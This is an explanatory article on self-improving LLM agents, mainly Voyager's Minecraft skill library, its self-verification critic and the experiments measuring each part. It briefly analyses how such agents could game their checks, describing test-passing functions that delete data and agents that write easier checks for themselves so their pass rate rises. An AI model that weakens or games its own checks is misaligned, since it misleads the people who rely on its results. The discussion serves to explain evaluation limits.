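# Self-improving LLM agents that write and test their own code: skill libraries and the limits of open-ended improvement

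## What does it mean for an agent to improve itself by writing code?

Self-improving LLM agents are systems built around large language models that write programs, test them and keep the ones that work, so that they can do more on later tasks. Some only add to a collection of stored programs, while others also edit the program that runs them. The approach drew wide attention in 2023 with Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft and saves what it learns as code, and research has grown quickly since. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) gathered 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 on AI systems that take part in their own improvement. About three quarters of them dated from 2026, though the search method favoured recent work. Nobody yet knows how far this process can go before people have to supply a better model, harder tasks or sounder tests.

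### From a language model to an agent

A large language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to produce text of its own, such as answers, plans or working code. The network consists of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a weight as the strength of one such connection. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. The weights normally stay fixed after training, so asking the model a question does not change them.

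A model by itself carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. It answers using what training left in its weights and the text in its context window. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for its Claude models, defines the context window as all the text a model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself, and compares it to working memory. The largest Claude windows hold a million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes), but accuracy falls as the window fills, so pasting in a full history is a poor substitute for lasting memory.

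A model alone also cannot open a file or run a program. Developers surround it with software that can, called the scaffold, or sometimes the harness. The two work in a loop, which OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes for its coding agent, Codex. The scaffold sends the model the user's request with some instructions. The model may reply with a request to use a tool, in which case the scaffold runs the tool and returns the result. The model then produces the next step, and the loop continues until it gives a final answer. Chen and colleagues use a definition that counts a model as an agent when it runs inside a loop with tools and memory, but not when someone calls it once.

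Suppose an analyst gives an agent a sales spreadsheet every Monday. Dates come in two formats, some rows appear twice, and the amounts are stored as text with currency signs. The model outputs a command to open the file, and the scaffold runs it and puts the first rows into the context window. The model then writes a function, `clean_sales`. The scaffold runs it and returns an error message because one date is "n/a". The model revises the function, the scaffold runs it again, and the tests pass. If the scaffold saves the function under its name with a short description, the agent can call it next Monday instead of starting over.

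*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent at time t as a pair, Aₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold. The scaffold consists of prompts, memory, tools, and the control logic that determines what runs when. Self-improvement is then an update from Aₜ to Aₜ₊₁ that the agent causes through its own activity and that persists afterwards.

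### What can change, and for how long

The shortest-lived change is to a single answer. When the model fixes the date bug, the better draft exists only in the context window and is lost with it. Ren and colleagues exclude this from their definition of self-improvement because the agent starts its next task exactly as it started the last one. Chen and colleagues include it as the least persistent form. The disagreement is partly about words, but it explains how "self-improvement" came to cover both a chatbot that rereads its draft and a program that rewrites its own source code.

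Saving `clean_sales` changes the skill library. Ren and colleagues define a skill as a named update that the agent retains and reuses. A skill library is the store of these updates together with a policy for retrieving them. The retrieval policy matters because even a thousand saved functions are of little use if the scaffold puts the wrong five into the context window. `clean_sales` also helps only with sales spreadsheets and very similar files.

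An agent can also edit the scaffold's own code. For example, it might make the scaffold show the model ten random rows of any file before the model writes any code, and rerun every test after each edit. Such a change, good or bad, affects how the agent handles all its tasks, including those that have nothing to do with spreadsheets.

The last part that can change is the model's weights. A developer or an automated pipeline can train the model on records of successful cleaning sessions until it writes good cleaning code without a library. Ren and colleagues describe this route as slower, more expensive and harder to reverse than changing the scaffold, but with more stable effects that reach across the model's behaviour. Agents that improve themselves by writing code mostly leave the weights alone and change the library and scaffold around a model that someone else has trained.

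A change to the scaffold affects more tasks than a new function in the library, and a change to the model's weights affects more still. The more tasks a change affects, the harder it is to find out what it did. How long a change lasts is only a rough guide to these differences, because a saved function, an edited scaffold and a retrained model all last until somebody replaces them. A function can even remain in use after the model that wrote it is replaced, since another model can call it.

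### Why code

Many agents keep their lessons as written notes, but code has some practical advantages. A computer can run it, so the model does not have to work through the procedure again each Monday and risk a new mistake. Tests can check it before the scaffold saves it. Other code can call it by name without repeating its contents. For example, a later function, `monthly_report`, can call `clean_sales` four times and add up the results. The analyst can also open the file and read what it does with duplicate rows, which nobody can do with a changed set of weights.

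Researchers were building program libraries on this reasoning before language models could write usable code. In *DreamCoder*, Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) argued that people can read, reuse and combine programs, and that programs tend to extrapolate where statistical methods interpolate. Their system worked in cycles of three phases. In the "wake" phase it searched for short programs that solved its training tasks, with a neural network ranking the candidates. In the "abstraction" phase it rewrote the solutions to expose shared fragments, and added a fragment to the library if this reduced the combined length of the library and the solutions. In the "dreaming" phase it trained the network on past solutions and on random programs drawn from the library. From 109 tasks on lists of numbers it built about 20 operations, and using these it found, in under ten minutes, a program that sorts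 a list in five function calls. The same program takes 32 calls in the starting language, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would need more than 10⁷² years to find it. Language models shortened the search in another way, because a model trained on a great deal of existing code can propose a plausible function at once. The survey *What Are Tools Anyway?* (2024) traces this work from DreamCoder to the language-model systems of 2023 and early 2024: Voyager; CREATOR, which made a new tool for each problem; CRAFT, which reduced the repetition; and TroVE, which built up reusable tools while it worked through its tasks.

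*Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) directly compares passing on a solution as code with passing it on in words. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, wrote a general Python function from three worked examples of a type of problem. It then turned three more examples into tests, and the system packaged the function with samples of how to call it. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model at less than a fifteenth of the price per call, used the function on 240 new problems of the same type. The function raised its accuracy from 61.6% to 99.6% on puzzles about tracking objects as they change hands, and from 66.4% to 79.7% on puzzles about working out the order of five objects from clues. When GPT-3.5 Turbo received GPT-4's reasoning in words instead, it scored 63.2% and 36.8%. This is strong evidence that code worked better than words on these two tasks, but both have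 a fixed procedure that a short program can capture. We can't conclude much from them about work such as judging the tone of an email, where nobody could write the function.

### "Better" presupposes a verifier

The agent in the example saved its function because the tests passed. Something always has to play this part. Chen and colleagues build it into their definition: a system improves itself when it takes part in producing a better version of itself or of its outputs, where some evaluator defines "better". The general name for whatever makes that decision is a verifier. It may be a proof checker, a test suite, a simulator, a second model acting as judge, or a person. (Usage varies, and Chen and colleagues themselves reserve "verifier" for checks that come with guarantees.)

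Suppose the tests for `clean_sales` require that every date be readable and that no row appear twice. A function that deletes every row with a date it can't read would pass, and so would one that returns an empty spreadsheet. The agent would store either function and call it each Monday, and `monthly_report` would leave out the deleted sales. A further test could compare the total with the bank statement, but someone would have to supply the statement.

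Even very small tests help. When Cai and colleagues let GPT-3.5 Turbo write the functions, it failed in all five attempts on three of the six problem types. On the hard puzzles, the function usually worked on little beyond the examples it was written from, and three new examples were enough to expose this. Error messages at the testing stage led the model to correct its mistakes in only two of 60 trials, and the procedure at that stage let it rewrite only the calls to the function, not the function itself.

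An agent can count as self-improving even if something else judges its work. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) allows outside verifiers, critics and even teacher models, as long as the loop runs without continuous human supervision. Earlier systems often failed to meet that condition. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, a program of the early 1980s, modified its own problem-solving rules, but Ren and colleagues report that its success depended heavily on the user, who in effect served as its verifier by interpreting the output and pruning the rules that led nowhere. They take this judgment from a 1987 work by Jürgen Schmidhuber, who co-wrote their survey and built rival systems, so it is not neutral.

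### Fixed tests, changing tests and recursion

The analyst could also keep 200 messy spreadsheets, with correct cleaned versions, in a folder that the agent cannot open. Scoring each new version of the agent on the same 200 files shows whether it has improved and by how much. Once the agent cleans all 200 correctly, the score cannot rise any further, so it no longer shows whether a change is useful.

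The test has to change for the agent to get past the ceiling. The agent might choose new tasks, such as invoices and then tax forms, with outside checks for each. Or it might write the checks as well. Both leave room for further improvement, but scores from different months are no longer directly comparable, and if the agent writes its own checks, a rising pass rate can come from better functions or from easier checks. Chen and colleagues make this the main division in their survey. They call improvement against a fixed, external evaluator bounded, and they expect it to converge. They call improvement open-ended when it also alters its own criteria or machinery, with no fixed outside standard, and it need not converge on anything. (Other researchers use "open-ended" for any process that keeps producing results that are both new and learnable.) They place nearly all of their 1,250 papers on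 the bounded side. A single annotator sorted the papers, largely with keyword rules, so the boundary is approximate, but the imbalance is too large to be explained by sorting errors.

Recursive self-improvement is improvement in which each gain also makes the system better at producing the next one. Storing `clean_sales` does not qualify, because it makes the agent better at cleaning spreadsheets but not at writing functions. An edit to the scaffold that leads the model to write functions with fewer bugs comes closer. The improvement becomes recursive if the agent then uses this advantage to find another such edit. The idea is much older than any system that could attempt it. The mathematician I. J. Good speculated in the 1960s about an "intelligence explosion" among machines that design better machines, and Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003 was a design for a program that rewrites itself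 only when it can prove that the change would be beneficial.

Chen and colleagues reserve the full, open-ended form of recursive self-improvement for systems that change their own criteria, but recursion and changing criteria can each occur without the other. An agent can get better at editing itself while the set of 200 spreadsheets stays the same, and another agent can go on inventing new tasks for years without learning any faster. Recursion by itself also does not imply acceleration. If every edit makes the next one possible but each brings half the gain of the one before, the total gain never exceeds twice the first.

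## How does Voyager write, test and store a skill?

Voyager adds functions to a skill library but doesn't change the rest of its scaffold or the weights of its models. It plays Minecraft, which is set in a large world made of blocks and has no final goal or fixed story. Players gather materials, make tools from them and use the tools to collect better materials. They have to make the tools in order, because a wooden pickaxe cannot collect iron ore and a stone one cannot collect diamonds. *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) divides the route to a first diamond into ten tasks. The player mines three logs, makes a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe, mines eleven blocks of cobblestone, makes a stone pickaxe and a furnace, mines three pieces of iron ore, smelts them, makes an iron pickaxe, and mines the diamond.

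Wang and colleagues wrote that list only for comparison. Voyager receives no route and has to choose its own tasks. It also never sees the screen. GPT-4 chooses the tasks, writes the programs and judges the results, and the version available at the time could only read text, so the scaffold describes the world to it in words and numbers. GPT-3.5 does the simpler writing jobs to save money. The whole loop fits in a few lines:

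```
repeat:
    task = choose_task(state, completed, failed)       # GPT-4
    code, feedback = none, none
    for round in 1 to 4:
        skills = library.find_five(task, feedback)
        code = write_code(task, state, skills,
                          code, feedback)              # GPT-4
        state, messages, errors = game.run(code)
        success, critique = judge(task, state)         # GPT-4
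        feedback = messages + errors + critique
        if success: leave the inner loop
    if success:
        library.add(code)
        completed.add(task)
    else:
        failed.add(task)
```

### Choosing the next task

An automatic curriculum chooses an agent's next task based on its current state and its record of past tasks. In Voyager, it is mainly a call to GPT-4. The prompt gives the overall goal, to "discover as many diverse things as possible", and describes what the character carries and wears, the blocks and creatures within 32 blocks of it, the type of landscape, the time of day, its health, hunger and position, and any chests it has seen. It also lists the completed tasks and the failed tasks. GPT-4 must write out its reasoning and then name a single task in a set format, such as mining a given number of a given block. The task should be new and not too hard for the character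 at this point.

GPT-4 estimates difficulty from the two lists and from what it learned about Minecraft in training, without using a formula. One sample inventory in the paper includes a furnace, a stone pickaxe, four pieces of raw iron and a piece of coal. An experienced player would smelt the iron next, and GPT-4 would probably propose the same. If the character starts in a desert, sand and cactus are better early targets than iron.

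GPT-3.5 writes five to ten questions about the situation, such as what a player can do after making a wooden pickaxe, and answers them, using pages from a Minecraft wiki if the developers attach one. GPT-4's prompt expands as Voyager completes tasks. At first it includes only basic inventory items, equipment, nearby blocks and position. Nearby creatures appear after five completed tasks, the full inventory after seven, and health, hunger, the time and GPT-3.5's answers after fifteen. The curriculum is automatic, but people decided how it begins. *VoyagerVision* (Smyth and Suglia, 2025), which extends Voyager with screenshots, reports that the first task is always to get one wooden log.

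Wang and colleagues' prompt forbids tasks that can't be checked from the character's status alone. Their example is "Placing 4 torches", which could only be confirmed by looking at the screen. The prompt excludes all placing, building, planting and trading, so Voyager's own curriculum never proposes building, which Smyth and Suglia describe as one of the two main pursuits in Minecraft. Voyager therefore rules out many tasks before writing any code because its verifier couldn't judge the results, and this greatly limits what it can learn.

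### Writing the program

Voyager acts by running JavaScript through Mineflayer, an open-source library of functions for controlling a Minecraft character. Mineflayer's functions are fairly detailed, so Wang and colleagues wrote simpler ones on top of them, called control primitives. `exploreUntil` walks in one direction until the character finds its target or runs out of time. `mineBlock`, `craftItem`, `smeltItem`, `placeItem` and `killMob` do what their names suggest (a mob is a creature in the game), and two more move items in and out of chests.

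These primitives handle tasks such as finding a way around a lake or aiming at a block, so Voyager only has to learn which primitives to call, in what order and after which checks. For example, the call `mineBlock(bot, "stone", 3)` looks for stone within 32 blocks, walks the character there and collects three pieces. According to *Minecraft gameplay and Voyager seed skills* (gigio1023, 2026), it also checks that the block's name is valid and, if it finds no such block nearby, sends a message that the character should explore first.

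GPT-4 receives the task, the character's state, general advice on the task from GPT-3.5, the primitives and five skills from the library. From the second round on, it also receives its previous program and the feedback on that program. It must explain what went wrong and write a step-by-step plan before it writes the code. Wang and colleagues tell GPT-4 that later functions will reuse this one, so it should check for the items it needs instead of assuming that the character has them. They also forbid infinite loops and searches beyond 32 blocks.

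GPT-4 follows these instructions unevenly. One skill printed in the paper, `mineTenCobbledDeepslateBelowY0`, equips an iron pickaxe without checking that there is one. A skill for catching fish searches for water in a loop that ends only when it finds some. The deepslate skill is also narrow, since it always tries to mine exactly ten blocks of one kind of rock. This is partly because of the prompt. Wang and colleagues ask for generic functions, but they also require each function to take the character as its only argument, so the number of blocks can't be an argument and ends up in the function's name.

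### Running and judging it

Suppose the task is to craft a stone shovel, an example from one of the paper's figures. A shovel needs one piece of cobblestone and two sticks. Sticks come from planks, and planks come from logs. When the scaffold runs GPT-4's program, the game's chat log fills with complaints: the character can't make sticks because it needs two more planks, and it can't make the shovel because it needs two more sticks. Minecraft doesn't produce these messages by itself. Wang and colleagues put them into the primitives so that a failed program would leave a useful explanation. With the messages in its prompt, GPT-4 writes a version that works backwards from the shovel. In simplified form, the part that deals with the wood is:

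```
if sticks < 2:
    if planks < 2:
        mineBlock("acacia_log", 1)
        craftItem("acacia_planks", 1)
    craftItem("stick", 1)
craftItem("stone_shovel", 1)
```

One log gives four planks and two planks give four sticks, so a single log is enough.

Some mistakes stop the program. In another example, GPT-4 wrote a function to craft an "acacia axe", presumably because the character had acacia wood. Minecraft has no such item, because every kind of wood makes the same wooden axe. The program stopped at line 18 with an error because no item had that name, and GPT-4 changed the item to a wooden axe, still made from three acacia planks and two sticks. The error message didn't contain the right name. GPT-4 knew it from training, which matters when judging how much of Voyager's success comes from the loop and how much from the model.

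A program can also run without errors and achieve nothing. Writing a check for each task by hand would be impractical because the curriculum keeps generating new ones, so Wang and colleagues use self-verification, in which the agent's own model judges whether the task was done. A separate call to GPT-4, which they call the critic, receives the task, GPT-3.5's advice about it and the character's state after the program has run. It returns its reasoning, a verdict of true or false and, if false, a suggestion. For example, if the task was to craft a wooden pickaxe and the character has six planks and four sticks but no pickaxe, the critic returns false and suggests making one from three planks and two sticks at the crafting table. Exceeding the task's requirements still counts as success.

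The critic has to infer what happened from the character's state after the run. In the worked examples in its prompt, raw iron counts as proof of mining iron ore, rotten flesh of killing a zombie, and a full hunger bar of having eaten. These clues are sensible but can mislead. A character that was already carrying rotten flesh would look as if it had just killed a zombie, and the critic has no direct way to tell the difference because its inputs include neither the program nor the inventory from before the run. One advantage of using the inventory is that the critic doesn't depend on the program's own messages, such as the deepslate skill's message that it has mined ten blocks, which appears whether or not it has.

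If the critic returns false, the prompt for the next round includes the chat messages, any errors and the critic's suggestion. After four rounds without success, the scaffold adds the task to the failed list and the curriculum proposes another, though it may propose the same task again later. (Smyth and Suglia give the default limit as three attempts, possibly counting only the retries after the first.) naem1023, who published notes on the released code, counts five model calls in a single pass: two for the background questions and answers, and one each for the task, the code and the verdict. By that count, a task that uses all four rounds takes eleven calls.

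The critic judges only complete runs. Smyth and Suglia see this as a weakness because a mistake in the first step of a long program goes unnoticed until the rest has run, and GPT-4 then has to rewrite the whole program. The problem is smaller for short tasks, such as crafting a shovel, than for long ones, such as building a house.

### Storing a skill and finding it again

Once the critic accepts the program, GPT-3.5 describes the main function in at most six sentences, leaving out its name. The description of `mineCobblestone`, for example, covers checking for a wooden pickaxe, crafting one if necessary, looking for stone and mining eight blocks. Another OpenAI model then converts the description into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text. This model has learned to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The scaffold stores the program with the embedding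 as its key.

The similarity of two embeddings is usually the cosine of the angle between them. For a query q and a stored key k, this is

similarity(q, k) = (q · k) / (|q| |k|)

where q · k means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, and |q| is the length of q as an arrow in space. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea. Let the first number stand for mining and the second for fishing. If the query is (0.8, 0.2), a mining skill at (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.99 and a fishing skill at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.35. The scaffold ranks all the stored skills in this way and puts the top five into the prompt.

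Voyager searches for skills using a general suggestion from GPT-3.5 for how to do the task, combined with the latest feedback from the game. This helps when the task and the useful skill have few words in common. For example, "craft a furnace" doesn't sound much like a description of mining stone, but a suggestion for making a furnace will mention that it takes cobblestone. Voyager repeats the search in each round, so feedback about missing planks can bring up a skill for making planks.

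Wang and colleagues tested the retrieval on 309 samples. The right skill came first in 80.2% of them and was among the top five in 96.5%, so including five skills instead of one supplies the right skill in about one more search in six. They do not explain how they decided which skill was the right one. The library was also small. Zhao et al., who built a later Minecraft agent called STEVE, list it at 172 skills in a comparison table. Li, Tagkopoulos and Tagkopoulos, in *SkillFlow*, search about 36,000 skills that people have shared on GitHub. They narrow down the candidates in four stages and note that irrelevant skills in the prompt make an agent perform worse. Voyager's 96.5% is good evidence that a simple lookup works for a couple of hundred Minecraft functions, but not that it would work for a much larger library.

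A stored skill is useful mainly because later skills can call it. If the character has no wooden pickaxe, `mineCobblestone` calls `craftWoodenPickaxe` in a single line. A stored skill for smelting iron similarly calls `craftFurnace`. Later programs can also call the shovel function, so GPT-4 can write a program that needs a shovel without working out again how to get the sticks and planks.

Mistakes can spread the same way. One skill printed in the paper, `craftWoodenPlanks`, contains a bug that neither GPT-4 nor the critic caught. The function looks for a log in the inventory and, if it finds none, calls another skill to mine one. But it then chooses the type of plank from the result of the first search, which was empty, so it tries to craft an item with no name. The function works only if the character already has a log, which was presumably the case when the critic accepted it. In the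 published pseudocode, a program enters the library after one success, and no later step retests or removes it. A new function that calls this one when the character has no log would fail, and GPT-4 would have to work out why from the error message.

### What never changes

Voyager calls its models over the internet and cannot change their weights. The control primitives, prompts, warm-up schedule and loop, with its four rounds and five retrieved skills, also stay as Wang and colleagues wrote them. After a hundred tasks, the differences are a larger skill library, two longer lists of tasks and a character with better equipment. In the notation of Ren and colleagues, θ is constant and only part of Σ changes.

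The skill library can be reused after the run that produced it. MineDojo's *Voyager* code repository includes instructions for loading a finished library and giving the agent a specific task, such as crafting a diamond pickaxe. The agent then splits the task into smaller goals instead of following the automatic curriculum. According to the instructions, this split is occasionally illogical, so users should check it and run it again if it looks wrong.

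Keeping so much fixed makes Voyager easy to understand but limits how it can improve. If GPT-4 repeatedly omits a check for a pickaxe, a person could read the failed programs and add a reminder to the prompt, but Voyager has no step that does this. It can store a function that includes the check, and GPT-4 may copy the check when that function is among the five retrieved skills. Without that example, GPT-4 is as likely to omit the check as before.

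### Where it goes wrong

Wang and colleagues report several failures in the loop. Sometimes the agent is still stuck after four rounds. The curriculum sometimes proposes impossible tasks, such as crafting a copper sword or chestplate, which did not exist in the game. GPT-4 also tends to use cobblestone as furnace fuel, although it doesn't burn, and sometimes calls functions that are not among the primitives.

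The copper sword has since become a real item. GamesBeat's *The Copper Age update* describes copper weapons, armour and tools as a new tier above stone, and Viberg (2025), in *Play The Copper Age today*, announced their release on 30 September 2025. Wang and colleagues tested Voyager on a much older version, so GPT-4's proposal was still a mistake. The change shows that which items exist depends on the version of the game, while a model with fixed weights keeps what it learned from its training text.

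Mistakes about items and functions do fairly little harm. GPT-4 can't craft an imaginary sword or burn cobblestone in the game, and it gets an error message if it calls a function that doesn't exist. The agent tries an impossible task for up to four rounds, then adds it to the list of failed tasks. The critic's mistakes are harder to catch because nothing in the loop checks its verdict. Wang and colleagues report that it occasionally misses a success, as when it did not treat spider string in the inventory as a sign that the character had beaten a spider. The agent then throws away a working program and tries again.

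Accepting a failed attempt does more lasting damage than rejecting a successful one, since it puts a faulty program in the library and marks the task as completed. Wang and colleagues do not report how often this happened. Smyth and Suglia provide one small measurement, from a version of Voyager that used a newer model, GPT-4o, and received screenshots so that it could attempt building. They checked the critic's verdicts by hand in 50 attempts at simple structures. The critic accepted 20 attempts, and was wrong about two of them, both pyramids. Building is probably harder to judge than mining, so the original Voyager's error rate may well have been lower.

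Wang and colleagues also tried replacing parts of the loop with people. In some trials, a person looked at the screen and acted as the critic, telling the agent what was wrong with a structure's shape. In others, a person replaced the curriculum and broke a large building into smaller steps. With this help, Voyager built a house and a Nether portal, a stone frame that leads to another part of the game's world.

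## What did the Minecraft experiments show?

Wang and colleagues ran Voyager three times with gpt-4-0314, the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Each run had 160 prompting rounds, and in each round GPT-4 wrote one program and the game executed it. Voyager collected about 63 different items per run, 3.3 times as many as the best of the other agents they tested. It also travelled 2.3 times as far and made its first wooden tool 15.3 times faster. Voyager clearly outperformed the other agents, but they were weak, and GPT-4's training data almost certainly included a lot of writing about Minecraft.

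### Voyager and its rivals

No existing language-model agent could play Minecraft without changes, so Wang and colleagues adapted three general methods to the game. In ReAct, the model writes out its reasoning before it acts. Reflexion adds a step in which the model comments on its past mistakes. AutoGPT, a popular open-source program, splits a large goal into subgoals and works through them. All three were told to explore the world and get as many items as possible, and none had a curriculum or a skill library. AutoGPT also had no critic and counted a subgoal as done whenever its program ran without an error, even if the program had achieved nothing.

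Voyager's three runs produced 63, 58 and 67 items, while AutoGPT's produced 11, 22 and 25. Each Reflexion run produced five, and no ReAct run produced more than four. Three runs is a small sample, but luck is unlikely to explain the difference, because Voyager's worst run produced more than twice as many items as AutoGPT's best.

The item count depends on where the character goes, since oak logs and birch logs count as separate items. Voyager's character passed through twelve types of terrain in the run with 67 items, eight in the run with 63, and five in the run with 58. AutoGPT's character never passed through more than four.

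The speed comparison is harder to trust. For each material, the table lists the average number of rounds each agent took to make its first tool, the spread, and the number of successful runs in brackets. ReAct and Reflexion made no tools.

| Agent | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 92 ± 72 (3/3) | 94 ± 72 (3/3) | 135 ± 103 (3/3) | never (0/3) |
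| Voyager without its library | 7 ± 2 (3/3) | 9 ± 4 (3/3) | 29 ± 11 (3/3) | never (0/3) |
| Voyager | 6 ± 2 (3/3) | 11 ± 2 (3/3) | 21 ± 7 (3/3) | 102 (1/3) |

The 15.3 figure comes from dividing the 92 rounds AutoGPT took to make its first wooden tool by Voyager's 6. With a spread of 72 rounds, another three runs could easily have given a ratio near 8 or above 20. Most of AutoGPT's delay came before that first tool. It then needed 2 more rounds for a stone tool and about 41 more for an iron one, compared with 5 and 10 for Voyager. The instructions probably explain part of the difference, because the goals in Voyager's curriculum prompt include better tools and equipment, whereas AutoGPT's goal was only to collect items.

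AutoGPT's figures are also inconsistent. The table shows it making iron tools in all three runs, but the item list for one of those runs contains no tools. If all three runs finished within 160 rounds and averaged 135, their standard deviation can't exceed about 43, so the reported 103 is either an error or some other measure. The item counts are a better guide to Voyager's lead than the speed ratios.

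Other researchers have roughly reproduced Voyager's early progress. For *ADAM*, Yu and Lu (2024) ran Voyager three times with GPT-4 Turbo, a later model. Voyager made wooden, stone and iron tools every time, after an average of 8, 10 and 27 steps, and found a diamond in two runs. Smyth and Suglia used GPT-4o and a limit of 30 rounds. Their version took 11 rounds to make a wooden pickaxe and 19 to make a stone one, and made an iron one in two of three runs. They suspect their version was slower because Wang and colleagues had written the prompts for GPT-4.

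Diamond tools are a different matter. Wang and colleagues' Voyager made one in a single run, a sword, at round 102.

### What the skill library added

In an ablation, researchers remove or replace a component and run the system again to measure what that component contributes. Without its library, Voyager made wooden and stone tools about as quickly as before. Iron tools took 29 rounds instead of 21, but the spreads overlap. The full version made a diamond tool once, and the version without a library never did. Because this happened in only one of six runs, the full version would have had the one success half the time even if the library had no effect.

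The better evidence from these runs is that discovery levelled off in the later rounds without the library. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the agent having no stored skills on which to build new ones. That is plausible, because GPT-4 can write a short program for a wooden pickaxe from scratch, but a later item may need a dozen steps that the library would already contain.

The researchers also tested the library directly. They emptied the character's inventory, moved the character to a new world, and gave the agent four tasks it had not done before instead of the usual curriculum, with a limit of 50 rounds. The averages again come with the number of successful runs.

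| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | never (0/3) | never (0/3) | never (0/3) | never (0/3) |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 39 (1/3) | 30 (1/3) | never (0/3) | 30 (2/3) |
| Voyager without its library | 36 (2/3) | 30 ± 9 (3/3) | 27 ± 9 (3/3) | 26 ± 3 (3/3) |
| Voyager | 19 ± 3 (3/3) | 18 ± 7 (3/3) | 21 ± 5 (3/3) | 18 ± 2 (3/3) |

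Voyager needed about a third fewer rounds with the skill library than without it. This is the clearest evidence for the library, because both versions used the same model and loop, and the version with the library did better on all four tasks. The library also helped a different agent, AutoGPT, which went from no successes in twelve attempts to four. But Voyager succeeded in eleven without the library, so the rest of its loop mattered more than the stored code.

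In the same test, Wang and colleagues asked Voyager for a diamond pickaxe. Without the library, it made one in two runs out of three, in about 36 rounds, though it never made a diamond tool in 160 rounds of free exploration. It could evidently write the necessary programs, so during exploration it must have spent its rounds on other things or had less luck finding diamonds.

The four new tasks combined familiar steps. A compass takes iron and redstone, and a golden sword takes gold and a stick, so the agent mostly had to mine, smelt and craft in a new order. A skill library ought to help with this sort of task, but the experiment doesn't show how much it would help with tasks that share few steps with earlier ones.

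### Removing the other parts

Replacing Voyager's automatic curriculum with a random one cut the number of items it found by 93%, which would leave about four. The random version picked each task at random from 101 items that Voyager had obtained, so a diamond sword could come up before the character had a wooden pickaxe. The drop shows that order matters a great deal in Minecraft, but not that a language model has to choose the order, because a simple program that sorted the items by their recipes might do well too. Voyager also found fewer items when it followed Wang and colleagues' ten-step route to a diamond than it did with the automatic curriculum, though a list of ten tasks leaves out most of what there is to find.

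Removing self-verification cut the number of items by 73%, to about 17, close to the average of 19 for AutoGPT, which also had no critic. Without a critic to confirm success, the agent spent all four rounds on every task, even if the first program had worked, so it could attempt at most 40 tasks in 160 rounds. The drop therefore reflects both the harm from moving on after failures and the time lost repeating successes.

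The choice of model mattered even more than the critic. Wang and colleagues report that Voyager found 5.7 times as many items with GPT-4 writing the programs as with GPT-3.5, which implies about 11 items for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 still chose the tasks and judged the results in the GPT-3.5 version, so the whole difference came from GPT-3.5's weaker code, which four rounds of feedback could not make up for.

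*EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with current models. Six models ran in the same scaffold for two hours of game time, with a fixed library of abilities and no automatic curriculum. With standard tools, the number of different items collected ranged from 19 for Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model, to 172 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest. The budgets are too different for a direct comparison with Voyager's 63, but an agent with a stronger model writing its programs evidently doesn't need a growing skill library to collect far more items than Voyager did.

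### How much did GPT-4 already know?

*Plancraft* (2024), a set of crafting problems for language models, notes that models may have encountered Minecraft's wiki, tutorials and other guides in training. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) tested how well Codex, an OpenAI model older than GPT-4, knew the game's recipes. Codex named the right ingredients for 66% of all items and 81% of those needed to make tools. It also got the quantities right for 55% and 69%, respectively. GPT-4 probably knew more. An agent that already knows most of the recipes still has to work out how to carry them out, but it doesn't have to discover that a pickaxe takes planks and sticks.

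Yu and Lu changed Minecraft's recipes so that what models had learned from the internet no longer matched the game, which is a good way to separate recall from learning. They list Voyager among their baseline agents, and report that none of the baselines got beyond raw iron within the step limit, while their own agent, ADAM, found diamonds.

ADAM experiments to find out which items each action requires. It starts with copies of the items it has encountered, performs an action, and records what it gained and lost. A language model then guesses which items were necessary. ADAM tests the guess by repeating the action without one of those items. If the product still appears, ADAM removes that item from the list of requirements, and if it never appears, the item was necessary. The actions are labeled with letters instead of names like `gatherWoodLog`, so the model can't guess from the name what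 an action does.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to Voyager. ADAM can choose the items it carries at the start of each experiment, so it doesn't have to gather them, although it begins the final task with nothing. Voyager didn't have this advantage, but its error messages normally list missing ingredients, which would reveal a changed recipe if the messages were updated to match.

Yu and Lu also tested how well different models inferred recipes from ADAM's records. GPT-4 Turbo, with ADAM's follow-up experiments, was right in all 35 cases under both the normal and the altered rules. Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta, was right in 23 cases under the normal rules and 16 under the altered ones. After extra training on questions about Minecraft, it was right in 27 and 15 cases, respectively, so the training helped only under the normal rules.

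GPT-4 Turbo can therefore learn unfamiliar rules when the scaffold provides controlled experiments. Voyager's scaffold doesn't provide them, and remembered recipes can influence GPT-4's choice of tasks, its programs and its verdicts. This suggests that Voyager's loop depends on roughly correct prior knowledge, and that a different loop around the same kind of model could depend on it much less.

Wang and colleagues openly rely on the model's prior knowledge. They designed the curriculum to draw on it, and made the wiki pages optional because GPT-3.5 already understood the game well. They expect a reference source to help more in areas that the model's training did not cover. The new-world test is good evidence that Voyager does more than recall what the model knows. Both versions used the same GPT-4, but the one with the library needed fewer rounds. Prior knowledge can't explain that difference,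 though it may explain how Voyager filled the library so quickly.

### Tools that find hidden ore

Voyager also had help from its control primitives. For example, `mineBlock` finds its target in the game's map data, even if solid rock hides the block. A human player has to dig or explore caves to find the same ore.

Yi and colleagues measured how much it helps an agent to locate blocks it cannot see, using their own agent instead of Voyager. Each model played ten worlds five times under each of two conditions. With standard tools, the agent could locate any block in the area around it. In the restricted condition, it could use only what was in its line of sight or had been learned by touching and moving things. Three mid-sized models reached a diamond in 76% to 94% of runs with standard tools and 32% to 40% with the restriction. Yi and colleagues also tested one of these models with the search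 range limited to 32 blocks, like Voyager's, and the model kept 98% of the advantage it had with standard tools.

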